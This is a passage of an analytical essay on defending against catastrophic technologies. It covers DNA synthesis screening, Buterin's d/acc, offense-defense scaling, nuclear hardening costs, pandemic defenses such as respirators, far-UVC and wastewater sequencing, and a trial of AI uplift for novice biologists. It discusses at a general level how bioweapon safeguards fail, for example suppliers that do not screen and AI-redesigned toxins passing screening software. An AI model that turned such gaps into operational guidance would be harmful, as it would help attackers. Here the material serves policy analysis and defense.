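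American policy relies on federal funding. A 2024 framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders. The minimum length screened would have dropped from 200 letters to 50 in October 2026, making smaller dangerous fragments easier to catch. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new one. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening a legal requirement if the European Parliament and member states approve it.

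The missing 20 percent matters more than its size suggests, because an attacker can seek it out. Suppose that companies with 80 percent of the market catch 95 percent of dangerous orders and the rest catch none. An attacker who chose a supplier at random, in proportion to market share, would have a 24 percent chance of success, but one who knew which companies didn't screen would almost always succeed. Companies that do screen also make mistakes. In a 2023 test that the FBI approved, MIT researchers placed disguised orders with 38 providers, and 36 filled them.

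Other gaps are harder to close by recruiting more companies. Laboratories can buy machines that make DNA on a bench. Companies generally don't share information about suspicious orders, so a customer refused by one can try another. Software that looks for resemblance to known threats is weakest against new designs. In October 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that toxins redesigned with AI had passed through some screening software. After the developers updated it, it caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work, though the researchers hadn't made the proteins to test them.

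Screening is still useful against people with limited skill, who need to buy what an expert could make. It becomes less useful as machines get cheaper, so governments would have to require screening inside the machines as well or accept that screening purchases is a temporary safeguard.

Some threats have no chokepoint. Easy nukes would need only everyday materials. Controls on DNA do little to stop someone from collecting a pathogen from nature or stealing one from a laboratory. Computing power is a possible chokepoint for advanced AI. When the dangerous actor is a state, it may own the supplier. Malicious software needs almost no physical ingredients and anyone with a copy can make another, so stopping an attack depends mainly on the security of the computers it targets.

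## Defensive acceleration and when defense can keep up

Even when an attacker needs nothing that a supplier could refuse to sell, defenders can try to make the attack fail. Buterin proposed a program for this in *My techno-optimism* (2023) and developed it in *d/acc*. He wants technology to advance quickly while favoring inventions that are better at protecting than at destroying and that don't need a central authority to decide who is dangerous.

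### What d/acc means

The "acc" comes from effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants technology to progress as fast as possible. Buterin shares much of its enthusiasm, pointing out that on a chart of life expectancy over the last century, even the world wars look small beside the gains from food, sanitation and medicine. But he thinks the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and the "d" describes the direction. Technology should help with defense, decentralize power and support democracy. Progress should also be differential, meaning that protective technologies should advance faster than dangerous ones.

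He wants decentralization, defense and progress together because of what happens when one is missing. Decentralized progress without defense may prevent a dictatorship for a while, but where attacking is easy, there is a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone posing as the protector and then ruling permanently. Defense without progress means slowing technology down, which delays large benefits and rewards whoever cheats.

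Defense without decentralization leads toward Bostrom's Panopticon, which Buterin cites as the extreme case. He objects that the central authority can be the source of danger. He says that government-funded virus research may have caused the Covid-19 pandemic, but nobody has established where the virus came from. His stronger example is the WHO, which told the public in March 2020 that Covid was not airborne and did not clearly say that it was until 2021. Its mistake affected advice around the world.

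Buterin criticizes many plans to save the world for giving a few people "extreme and opaque power" and hoping that they use it wisely. When OpenAI's board tried to fire the company's chief executive in November 2023, it refused to give detailed reasons, and most of the staff threatened to leave. Buterin also ran nine small online polls asking whether people would prefer to delay highly advanced AI by ten years or let one group, such as a company, a government or a multinational body, monopolize it. A majority chose delay every time. His respondents are unlikely to represent the public, but the result suggests that even people interested in the problem would struggle to find a guardian they trust.

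He divides defensive technology into four fields. Two deal with the physical world, and two deal with information.

| Field | What it protects against | Some of Buterin's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Physical defense | Military attacks and broken supply chains | Missile interceptors, satellite internet, local production of necessities |
| Biological defense | Pandemics, natural or deliberate | Air filters, fast tests, vaccines that many facilities can make |
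| Cyber defense | Hacking and theft, where people easily agree on who the attacker is | Security chips in phones, hardened operating systems |
| Information defense | Scams and false claims, where people may disagree about who the attacker is | Prediction markets, Community Notes |

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, adds a correction to a post when users who normally disagree find the correction helpful. It illustrates what Buterin means by decentralized defense, because no official decides what is true.

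He imagines a pandemic reaching a city in 2042. Within a day of scientists identifying the virus, people can update their pocket air testers to detect it. Open instructions for a vaccine should be available within weeks, and any modern medical facility can follow them. At first most people change nothing, because filters already clean indoor air. Over the next two months about 60 percent of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay home if they are infected. Together with the filters, this is enough to make the disease disappear without anyone having to find the person who released the virus, if there was one.

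Local vaccine production carries a risk, because some of the equipment and skills it requires are also useful for altering viruses. Spreading them widely could increase E, Sotos's term for the number of people able to cause a catastrophe. Buterin accepts that some technologies are hard to classify as offensive or defensive, but he thinks the principle is still useful, much as people can value freedom while disagreeing about borderline cases. His argument is reasonable for air filters, which are almost useless as weapons, but less reassuring for biotechnology, where somebody would have to judge each tool.

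### Switzerland, Zomia and the steppe

Buterin argues that places that are easy to defend also tend to be freer. Switzerland gives great power to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum, and he attributes its survival partly to clever politics and partly to its mountains. Another example is Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, where, according to the anthropologist James C. Scott, many peoples lived for centuries outside the control of any state. Buterin contrasts these places with the Eurasian steppe, which is flat and open to invaders. He thinks the best places are easy to trade with but hard to invade, as islands are.

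These examples make the connection plausible, but they are only a few selected cases. French armies invaded Switzerland in 1798 despite the mountains and replaced the old confederation with a centralized republic that lasted five years. Scott limits his account of Zomia to the period before about 1950, because roads, aircraft and telephones later let governments reach the hills. New technology can therefore remove a natural defensive advantage, which is why Buterin wants people to keep building new advantages for defense.

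The examples also concern invading armies. Mountains don't stop a resident with a homemade bomb, so the examples support Buterin's claim about freedom from conquest better than they support the case for defense against Type-1 vulnerabilities. Defenses against those vulnerabilities have to work inside the country, as clean air does.

### Protection arriving first

Buterin acknowledges that effective altruists proposed the central idea before him, under the name differential technological development. Bostrom introduced the term in 2002 for the principle of slowing dangerous technologies, especially those that threaten humanity's survival, and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce such threats. Researchers at Oxford later distinguished three kinds of useful technology: those that make a dangerous technology safer, those that protect people from it, and substitutes that provide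 the same benefit without the danger.

The order in which dangerous and protective technologies arrive matters because people are exposed until the protection exists. If a dangerous technology arrives ten years before the protection against it, and each unprotected year carries a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe before the protection arrives is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. If researchers develop the protection four years sooner, the chance falls to about 26 percent. If they also delay the dangerous technology by three years, it falls to about 14 percent.

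Bostrom's version gives equal weight to slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, whereas Buterin strongly prefers speeding up. Buterin also cares about who controls the resulting technology. A government that secretly developed a vaccine and kept the formula to itself could satisfy Bostrom's principle if the vaccine protected everyone in an emergency, but it would not satisfy d/acc. In practice they agree about a lot. Bostrom would welcome better vaccines and safer laboratories, and Buterin has no objection to secure software or clean energy.

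They disagree about how far this can go. Bostrom considers such measures partial because some destructive technologies might keep their advantage even at technological maturity, when humanity has developed nearly every capability that is physically and economically possible. In the example, the protection would then never arrive, and speeding up research would be useless because there would be no protection to find. A three-year delay would still postpone the danger by three years, but once the technology existed, the chance of catastrophe over the following 50 years would be about 92 percent.

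Buterin answers in *d/acc* that slowing down cannot work forever either, at least in a world that isn't totalitarian. This is true, but it doesn't show that a defense exists, and nobody knows how many dangerous technologies lack one. For now, we can only look at how attack and defense compare in particular fields.

### How the balance shifts as both sides spend more

The offense-defense balance is how much attackers must spend to succeed compared with what defenders must spend to stop them. Which side a new technology favors can change as both sides invest more. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe model the attacker's chance of success as a function of the attacker's and the defender's investments, and study how this chance changes as both investments grow together.

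In Garfinkel and Dafoe's models of ground invasions and of attacks on software, growth in investment favors the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high. They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

A simplified invasion with invented numbers shows how defense can keep up. A border has 100 sectors, and at most 1,000 attackers fit into one sector at a time. To break through a sector, the attackers need at least 600 soldiers there and three times as many as the defender has there. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly across the sectors.

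- With 500 soldiers on each side, the attacker is too weak to break through anywhere.
- With 10,000 on each side, only 100 defenders hold each sector, and 1,000 attackers easily defeat them.
- With 40,000 on each side, 400 defenders hold each sector, and 1,000 attackers are too few.

In the second case, the attacker wins because it can concentrate its forces and the defender can't. In the third case, the defense is saturated. The defender has covered every sector so well that even the largest attack that fits in one will fail, so the attacker gains nothing by recruiting more soldiers.

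The same thing happens when two sides search for hidden weak points. Suppose a system has 100 of them, and the defender repairs every one it finds. The two sides search independently, and each has the same chance of finding any particular weak point. The attacker can use only those that it finds and the defender misses.

| Chance that each side finds a given weak point | Average number open to the attacker | Chance that at least one is open |
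|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1 | 63 percent |
| 10 percent | 9 | Over 99.9 percent |
| 50 percent | 25 | Over 99.9 percent |
| 90 percent | 9 | Over 99.9 percent |
| 99 percent | 1 | 63 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 0.1 | About 10 percent |

The attacker does best when both sides have invested a moderate amount. More investment by both sides eventually helps the defender, but the defender has to find almost everything before it is safe. A society partway there might conclude that defense is hopeless when it needs to spend much more. It might also run out of money or suffer a devastating attack before its defenses are good enough.

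Garfinkel and Dafoe's result applies when both sides increase their spending. Lone attackers have far smaller budgets than the societies they attack, which should help the defender, but many of them together can search as thoroughly as a rich opponent. If 8,200 people each have a 1 percent chance of finding a given weak point, at least one will almost certainly find it, so the defender has to find nearly every weak point first. The model also assumes a fixed number of weak points. If engineers keep adding new ones, as they do in software, the defender may never reach saturation.

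### Fixes that people can copy and buildings that they can't

Saturation is much cheaper when a defender can pay to develop a fix once and then copy it. Suppose a vaccine costs $10 billion to develop and $5 per person to make and deliver. Protecting 8.2 billion people would cost about $51 billion, of which development adds only about $1.20 per person. A software fix can be even cheaper to distribute. Anybody with the equipment can copy an open-source vaccine design, so Buterin's preference for such vaccines makes sense both for their cost and for their effect on who has power.

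Reinforcing buildings is different because each one needs its own concrete. If blast-resistant housing cost an extra $20,000 per person, protecting everyone would cost $164 trillion, more than the world produces in a year.

Even then, an attacker could respond cheaply with a larger nuclear bomb. The distance at which a nuclear blast reaches a given pressure grows with the cube root of the bomb's explosive yield. If stronger buildings halved the distance at which the blast destroyed them, the destroyed area would fall by three quarters, but a bomb with eight times the yield would destroy the original area. At the B83 bomb's average cost of $8,000 per kilotonne, raising the yield from 15 to 120 kilotonnes would cost less than $1 million. Rebuilding a large city to a higher standard would cost many billions, and no known way of hardening cities would eliminate such a large difference in cost.

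Shelters are more affordable. Switzerland has shelter places for roughly its whole population because the law has long required owners of new housing to build shelters or pay toward public ones. At an assumed $2,000 per place, sheltering the world would cost about $16 trillion, the same as running the Panopticon for 14 years at Bostrom's estimated cost. But a shelter helps only people who reach it in time. People may have a few minutes of warning before a missile strike, but they may have none before an attack with a bomb carried into the city center. Shelters also would not prevent the destruction of the city above them.

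Missile interceptors have a similar limit. If a country fires two at each of 1,000 incoming warheads, and each interceptor independently has a 90 percent chance of working, about ten warheads still get through. Interceptors also cannot stop a bomb delivered by van.

Nuclear weapons are therefore the hard case for d/acc. Something better might be invented, but Buterin doesn't offer a way to harden cities against them. In *My techno-optimism*, he says resilient infrastructure is more underrated than missile defense, because most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains rather than the explosions. Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) also expect most deaths to come from indirect effects. They estimated in *Nature Food* that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine after soot blocked sunlight. Some scientists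 think much less soot would reach the upper atmosphere.

If either account is roughly right, food reserves and crops that tolerate cold could save far more people than stronger walls. This applies best to a war that ends, because in the easy nukes scenario a rebuilt city could be destroyed again.

### Adapting when an attack can't be prevented

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues describe resilience more systematically. Restricting who can develop or use a dangerous AI system becomes harder as more developers learn to build one, and restrictions also block useful applications. They therefore recommend adaptation alongside restrictions, meaning measures that reduce the harm from an AI capability for a given number of people who have it.

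"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" traces a chain of events from the harmful use of an AI system to the first damage and then to the wider consequences. A society can intervene at each step. It can avoid the harmful use, for example by making it illegal or less rewarding. It can defend against the use, so that an attempt doesn't cause damage, and it can remedy the damage, so that the first harm doesn't spread. If somebody attacks a power grid with AI, criminal penalties may prevent the attempt, better security may stop it from working, and backup generators may keep hospitals open if the attack succeeds.

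Bernardi and colleagues recommend a continuing cycle in which a society identifies risks, works out responses and puts them into practice. They define resilience as the ability to carry out this cycle. A society with a fixed stock of generators can be well prepared for blackouts but bad at adapting to a danger nobody foresaw.

Each of the three kinds of measure reduces one number in the earlier calculation of deaths from a Type-1 vulnerability. Avoiding use reduces the number of attempts, defending reduces the success rate, and remedying reduces the deaths from each success. The starting case had 8,200 attackers, a 10 percent success rate and 2 million deaths per success. If society halved all three numbers, the total would fall from about 1.6 billion to 205 million, far below Bostrom's threshold for devastation.

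Halving the number of attackers and their success rate achieves much less against the pathogen that kills 2 billion people. With 41 attackers instead of 82 and a success rate of 5 percent instead of 10, the chance of at least one success is still about 88 percent. Nearly all the protection would have to come from limiting how many people one release could kill. Legal penalties might contribute almost nothing, since they don't deter the apocalyptic residual.

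Adaptation also takes time, and the time available depends on how quickly a capability spreads. Restrictions on access can therefore be useful even if they eventually fail, as long as people use the delay to build defenses. A society that restricts a technology for ten years without preparing will be almost as vulnerable afterward as it would have been at the start.

### Who pays for defense

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, welcomes Buterin's essay for bringing together ideas that people often think conflict. He also objects that much protection is a public good, which markets undersupply because the buyer gets only part of the benefit. Suppose an air filter costs a shop $500 a year and saves the owner $200 in sick leave and customers and their families $1,500 in illness costs. Society would gain $1,200 if the owner bought the filter, but the owner would lose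 $300 and so doesn't buy it.

Markets supply defenses better when the buyer gets the protection. Cryptocurrency owners lose their money if hackers break into their wallets, so they have a strong reason to buy secure ones. Buterin notes that most of this money has gone unstolen for over a decade, although anyone able to break into the wallets could take hundreds of billions of dollars anonymously. A defense against a rare global catastrophe is much harder to sell because buying it barely changes the buyer's own risk.

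Philanthropy is one way to fill the gap. Balvi, which funds research on Covid and other airborne diseases, began after Buterin unexpectedly received a large amount of a cryptocurrency called Shiba Inu in 2021. It has supported work on air quality, vaccines and cheap tests, and it requires projects to be open source. Private money can thus support neglected defenses, but nobody can plan on such windfalls.

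Investors can fund defenses that make a profit. In its interview with Buterin, 80,000 Hours advertised "def/acc at EF", a program run by Entrepreneur First, which helps people start companies. This approach suits products that customers will buy for their own benefit. Buterin encourages it and points out that many technologies that help people survive are also valuable in ordinary times. Batteries, for example, support clean energy and keep the lights on when the grid fails. Defenses that are useful only in a disaster need another source of money.

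Blockchain communities have tried letting small donors direct a shared fund. Under quadratic funding, a project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations:

total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

If 100 people give $1 each, the project receives 100², or $10,000, with $9,900 coming from the fund. If one person gives $100, the project receives only that $100. The formula rewards projects that benefit many people a little, which is what a public good does. (When the fund is too small to pay every project in full, organizers reduce all the payments.)

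Unless organizers check identities, one donor can cheat by splitting $100 among 100 false accounts, which turns it into $10,000. Cryptography can help, because a zero-knowledge proof lets people show that they are unique citizens of a country without revealing who they are.

A deeper problem appeared in the Gitcoin Grants rounds, which used this method to fund projects around Ethereum. Some of the highest earners in the fourth round were Twitter influencers whose work many people disliked. Buterin observed that donors could reward a good project but had no way to penalize a harmful one, and that a neutral system would fund both sides of a war. He proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's total. Gitcoin tried this in the fifth round, and many participants hated it. A fund for defense therefore needs someone to decide what counts as defense, and decentralized groups find such negative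 judgments especially difficult.

Governments have much more money and some successful methods. In 2009 five countries and the Gates Foundation made an advance market commitment, promising $1.5 billion to companies that supplied poorer countries with vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of fatal pneumonia in children. Companies therefore knew before they invested that somebody would pay. Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder (2020) credit the vaccination campaign with saving about 700,000 lives, though they note that it's hard to say how many of those would have been saved without the commitment. The method works best when buyers can describe the product in advance, which is possible for an air filter but difficult for a vaccine against an unknown disease.

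Funding defenses gives a government much less power over people than surveillance does, so it conflicts less with decentralization. A future dictator couldn't use a school's air filters to find dissidents, for example. Buterin accepts some government intervention for similar reasons, when it prevents a worse loss of freedom later.

Liability can also make private owners pay for protection. In *d/acc*, Buterin suggests holding the owners and operators of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to secure it. But a company can't lose more than it has. If a company worth $50 million has a 1 percent chance of contributing to a $10 billion disaster, the expected harm is $100 million, while its own expected loss is at most $500,000. It would spend far too little on security unless the law also required it to carry insurance or meet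 minimum standards.

The public-good objection therefore shows that d/acc needs public money, rules or donors. It doesn't favor universal surveillance, which is also a public good and would need full government funding.

### Whether defense has to work in every field

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raise a harder objection in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). If many people have access to very capable AI, defense has to hold in every domain where an attack could be catastrophic, which they call a very strong requirement. Excellent protection against pandemics does not stop a different kind of weapon, and attackers can choose the domain with the weakest defense.

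If there are ten such domains, and defenders have an independent 95 percent chance of succeeding in each, the chance that the defenses hold in all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. Even at 99 percent each, it is only about 90 percent. Nuclear explosions already look like a domain in which hardening fails.

One reply is that defenders can use several layers in each domain. If three independent layers each have a 20 percent chance of failing, all three fail only 0.8 percent of the time. The chance that defenses hold in all ten domains is then about 92 percent, even though no single layer is very good. Layers are rarely fully independent, however. A power failure could shut down the air filters, the laboratories and the communications network at once.

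Stored food, backup power and local production help after a pandemic, a cyberattack or a war, without anyone having to predict which one will happen. They make it less likely that a failure in one domain devastates civilization, though they can't do much against a disease that kills most people before supplies run out.

Preventive policing would likewise have to recognize the preparations for every kind of attack, and surveillance software trained to notice bomb-making could miss a dangerous genetic sequence. But policing can work where no physical protection exists, because officers who stop a bomb maker in time protect a city that could not withstand the blast.

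A mixed strategy would use hardening where it works and control the ingredients elsewhere. For nuclear weapons, that means continuing to restrict plutonium and enriched uranium, and holding back inventions such as laser enrichment. Buterin counts nuclear non-proliferation among the successes of slowing technology down, but he also says that such strategies cannot work forever. If he is right, the controls would eventually fail, and unless someone found an affordable protection against nuclear explosions, d/acc could then offer only resilience.

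## Engineered pandemics as a test of hardening

Hardening does little against a nuclear explosion, but it should do much better against a disease, because defenders have a chance to stop it each time it passes from person to person. Bostrom and Buterin both treat an engineered pandemic as a central danger, so it is a fair test of whether defenses could remove the need to watch every possible attacker.

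### When an outbreak dies out

The basic reproduction number, R₀, is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune and nobody takes precautions. If precautions bring the average below 1, each generation of cases is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out, even if nobody learns who started it.

Suppose R₀ is 6, which is about twice the figure for the first strain of Covid-19 but well below that for measles. Precautions then have to block more than five out of every six transmissions. Let c be the fraction of people who use some measure and e the share of transmission that it blocks. If the measure works in only one direction, like a respirator that cleans the air its wearer breathes in but not the air they breathe out, the new reproduction number is

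R = R₀ × (1 − e × c)

Setting R to 1 gives the coverage needed:

c = (1 − 1/R₀) / e

If a measure is 90 percent effective, about 93 percent of people would have to use it (0.833 / 0.9). A measure less than 83 percent effective would fail even if everyone used it.

A respirator that also cleans the wearer's breath works twice when both people in a conversation wear one. If everybody wears it for a random fraction c of their contacts, then

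R = R₀ × (1 − e × c)²

c = (1 − 1/√R₀) / e

and the coverage needed falls to about 66 percent. But this figure assumes that everyone wears the respirator some of the time. If the same people always wear one and the others never do, infections concentrate among the people who never do, and they are also the ones who pass the disease on most. The formula becomes

R = R₀ × (1 − c + c × (1 − e)²)

and the coverage needed is about 84 percent. At 66 percent, R would still be about 2.1, so a campaign that won over two thirds of the public and alienated the rest would fail.

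Getting R just below 1 isn't enough if many people are already ill. If 10,000 people have the disease and R is 0.95, about 190,000 more will catch it before it disappears. If R is 0.5, only about 10,000 more will. Several partly effective measures can greatly reduce R when combined. If cleaner air, masks and staying home when ill each halved transmission independently, R would fall from 6 to 0.75.

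### Masks, air and light

In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt sets out a plan for building such defenses. He thinks the only reliable protection is to prevent infection. Scientists can design a vaccine within a day of reading a virus's genome, and governments hope to have one ready after 100 days. But the omicron variant of Covid-19 had infected a quarter of the United States and perhaps half of Europe 100 days after scientists sequenced it. A virus released in several airports would get a faster start.

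Ordinary masks are far less than 90 percent effective in practice. Jason Abaluck and colleagues (2022) ran a randomized trial in 600 Bangladeshi villages, where a campaign raised mask wearing from 13 to 42 percent and symptomatic Covid infections fell by about 9 percent. The trial measured the effect of persuading people to wear masks, so it is weaker evidence of how well a good mask works for someone who always wears it.

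Esvelt wants much better equipment, probably a comfortable respirator with a battery-powered pump that pushes filtered air to the nose and mouth. He estimates that someone who shares a small room with a measles patient might face as many as 10,000 infectious units of virus, and that a respirator with the best filters would cut this to between one and six. Even that might cause an infection, so he suggests adding germicidal lights inside the device. Wearers could also infect themselves by touching a contaminated surface as they take off the respirator. When he wrote, nobody had developed affordable equipment that met his standard, though he thought doing so would require no fundamental advance.

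Esvelt would give protective equipment first to workers who supply food, water, power, policing and healthcare, roughly a tenth of the American population. The purpose is to keep society running while everyone else avoids contact, because people can't stay home for long without food or electricity. Even perfect protection for a tenth of the population would only reduce the reproduction number from 6 to 5.4. Esvelt estimates that a stockpile would cost less than $300 per person. If that buys equipment for one worker, a country of 70 million could equip 10 million workers for under $3 billion.

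Buildings can protect people who won't wear protective equipment. Aircraft replace their cabin air more than 20 times an hour, and passengers caught Covid less often on board than in other indoor spaces. If ventilation were the only thing removing virus from a room, going from two air changes an hour to 20 would cut the concentration by 90 percent. But most buildings would need expensive and often noisy equipment to match an aircraft.

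Far-UVC, ultraviolet light with a wavelength of about 200 to 230 nanometers, may be more practical. It kills microbes in the air and on surfaces but barely gets past the outermost layer of the skin or the eyes' tear film. Esvelt writes that every 1 to 2 millijoules per square centimeter removes about 90 percent of the infectious microbes. American guidelines for skin at the time allowed 478 millijoules a day, which over eight hours is enough to remove 90 percent every one to two minutes. Ewan Eadie and colleagues (2022) tested the lamps in a room-sized chamber with a continuous release of bacteria. The lamps cut the concentration in the air by 98 percent, the equivalent of 184 extra air changes an hour.

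That result concerns bacteria in a chamber. In 2022 Esvelt called the effect on transmission between people untested and proposed testing it by fitting lamps in many workplaces and switching on a random half. He also doubted that the lamps alone could contain a new disease as contagious as measles. When two people talk face to face, the virus crosses the gap in about a second, and in that time light at the guideline level would kill less than 5 percent of it. Killing 90 percent in that time would take at least 60 times the guideline dose if the light stayed on for eight hours. Lamps that brighten only when someone speaks or coughs would need a much lower dose, but they would still require higher limits and therefore more safety studies.

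Price is another obstacle for far-UVC lamps. Esvelt puts their cost at $10,000 to $20,000 a year per 100 square meters, and the cost of common infectious diseases in the United States at about $2,000 a year per worker. A 100-square-meter office with ten workers therefore loses $20,000 a year to illness, and the lamps would have to prevent at least half of that loss to pay for themselves. They wouldn't prevent the infections workers catch at home or on the bus. Esvelt hopes that light-emitting diodes will make far-UVC much cheaper, but says their efficiency would have to rise at least fiftyfold first.

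### Finding an agent nobody is looking for

An ordinary laboratory test looks for a particular virus, so it misses a new one. Esvelt proposes a network that would look for anything that spreads. Every known organism and virus carries its instructions in DNA or RNA, and every pandemic grows exponentially at first. The network would work in four steps:

1. Staff collect wastewater each day at large airports, including sewage from arriving aircraft.
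2. A laboratory reads all the genetic material in the sample without selecting any of it. Most of it comes from bacteria, food and human cells.
3. Software counts how often each short stretch of sequence appears and searches for any whose share keeps growing exponentially, or that starts to appear at several airports.
4. Scientists work out what the growing sequence belongs to, then make a sensitive test for it and map how far it has spread.

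Step 3 doesn't require anyone to know what the agent is or whether it makes people ill. This matters most for a disease like HIV, which can spread for years before causing serious symptoms. A false alarm, perhaps from a harmless bacterium that has temporarily become more common, wastes some laboratory work. Wastewater also mixes material from thousands of people, so the network can find an outbreak without identifying any of them.

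Suppose a new virus doubles every four days in a city of five million. When 1 percent of the residents have caught it in the past week, one sequence in 50 million in the city's wastewater comes from the virus. The laboratory reads a billion sequences a day, and its software raises the alarm at 20 from the same unknown source. That happens when 50,000 people have caught the virus in the past week. Earlier infections bring the total to about 71,000, and if the results take three days, the total by the time anyone sees them is

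71,000 × 2^(3/4) ≈ 120,000

The inputs are invented, but changing them one at a time shows what matters:

| Case | Infections when the alarm arrives |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 120,000 |
| Laboratory reads ten times as many sequences | 12,000 |
| Results take one day instead of three | 85,000 |
| Virus doubles every two days | 155,000 |
| Nose swabs from 1,000 residents a day, with an alarm at three infected people | 36,000 |

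Swabs do well here because much more of the genetic material in an infected person's nose comes from the virus. But they need volunteers, and they miss agents that aren't present in the nose.

An alarm that reaches people at 120,000 infections helps only if they act on it. If everyone immediately took precautions that held R at 0.75, at most about 360,000 more people would catch the virus. If governments spent two weeks arguing first, the virus would infect more than a million people in that city alone. An attacker could also start outbreaks in many cities at once.

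Detection is cheap compared with the damage a pandemic could cause. Esvelt estimated that monitoring all 328 American ports of entry would cost under $1 billion a year, and that a basic global network at major airports might cost tens of millions. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project named after this idea, is now SecureBio Detection, part of a nonprofit that Esvelt co-founded.

### Delay, and a world that no longer needs it

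Esvelt puts "delay" first because defenses take years to build. He wants governments to stop paying for research that tries to identify which animal viruses could cause a pandemic, and to agree on a treaty against such experiments modeled on nuclear test bans. Supporters of this research hope it will help prepare for natural outbreaks. Esvelt expects it to kill a hundred times as many people as it saves, because most of these viruses would never have reached humans, while a published list would be available to anyone with the skill to misuse it. That ratio depends on how likely misuse is, which nobody has measured. Esvelt would also require companies to screen DNA orders and laboratories to insure against catastrophes.

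Esvelt's plan includes some policing until the defenses are ready. He wants intelligence agencies to monitor extremists who might welcome mass death, and to look for links between them and people with the right training. Bostrom instead suggests background checks, monitoring the staff of some laboratories, and licensing amateur biologists. Like Esvelt, he favors technology for monitoring outbreaks.

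The number of people to watch is small enough to make this worth trying. Esvelt estimated in 2022 that perhaps 30,000 people with doctorates had the relevant skills. If one in a million of them is willing to cause a catastrophe, the chance that the group includes such a person is 3 percent. At one in 10,000, the chance is 95 percent. Screening people when they are hired wouldn't be enough, because people change. Seiichi Endo trained as a virologist, joined Aum Shinrikyo in 1987 and started its biological weapons program in 1990.

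Esvelt's policing could end once the defenses worked, since he thinks a civilization can become "virtually immune" to the misuse of biology. Carl Shulman (2020), in *Envisioning a world immune to global catastrophic biological risks*, extrapolates the falling price of sequencing to a point where laboratories, airports and eventually homes can check constantly for any new organism. Infected people could then isolate before they infected many others. He points to the Italian town of Vò, which tested everyone early in the Covid pandemic and found the virus in 3 percent of people, then in 0.3 percent ten days later, and eventually in none. Shulman thinks many countries will probably be able to afford this kind of testing by 2050.

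For a disease that testing can't control, Shulman considers whether rich countries could live at safety standards inspired by those of the strictest laboratories, with filtered air and sterilized entrances. Space in such a laboratory cost $700 to $1,200 per square foot. At the lower price, giving everyone in the world 100 square feet, about what the average Indian has at home, would cost $574 trillion, or nearly five years of world output. Shulman expects mass production to cut the price severalfold. He guesses that with years of warning some rich countries could meet these standards using today's technology, but only by mobilizing as they did for the Second World War.

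Shulman concludes that the danger could be a temporary "time of perils". With a constant 0.05 percent chance of catastrophe each year, civilization would last about 2,000 years on average. If good defenses ended the danger after 50 years, the total chance of catastrophe would be only about 2.5 percent. Sotos's model gives much shorter lifespans because it assumes the weapon always works, whereas the defenses Shulman proposes are meant to stop it from working. Shulman's conclusion depends on whether people would build the defenses without first suffering a catastrophe.

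Shulman also warns that accidents could be a bigger danger than attacks. Workers in past weapons programs often infected themselves, and he calculates that if a large secret program ever succeeded in making pandemic agents, one of them would probably escape within a few decades. Clean air protects people wherever the disease came from, even if it came from a government's own laboratory.

### Whether AI helps beginners

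AI could increase the number of people with dangerous skills by coaching beginners. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, spent eight weeks in a Massachusetts laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that mimic steps in producing a virus, using a harmless virus. Seventy-seven could use the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as well as the internet, and 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

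The main measure was whether people finished all three core tasks. Four in the AI group did (5.2 percent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the internet group, but chance could plausibly explain the gap. Hong and colleagues pooled the results afterward and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

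The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks. It can't rule out a moderate effect, because so few people succeeded. Experts and forecasters had expected 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group to finish. At the actual success rates, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

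The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because the organizers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some tasks. It may also have understated what AI can do, because participants had four hours of training with AI and couldn't study at home, and many never uploaded a photograph of their work for a model to examine. Newer models are also more capable, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. They also did not test how much AI helps people who already have training, such as the 30,000 in Esvelt's estimate.

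Even a modest increase in successful attempts matters if one success is enough to cause a catastrophe. If beginners had a 10 percent chance of causing one over some period, multiplying the number of successful attempts by 1.4 would raise that chance to about 14 percent, and multiplying it by 2.6 would raise it to about 24 percent. Good defenses would weaken the link between the number of attackers and the harm. If everyday precautions held R at 0.75, a release that infected 100 people would end after about 400 infections, and a thousand such releases would infect about 400,000 people, far below the threshold for devastation.

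### Mirror bacteria

This reasoning assumes that the disease spreads between people and that detectors can read its genes. Both assumptions could fail for mirror bacteria, which don't exist yet. Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars, and a mirror bacterium would do the opposite. In December 2024 Katarzyna Adamala and colleagues warned in *Science* that such a bacterium could cause disease in humans, animals and plants because immune systems might not recognize it. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records a workshop that followed up these concerns.

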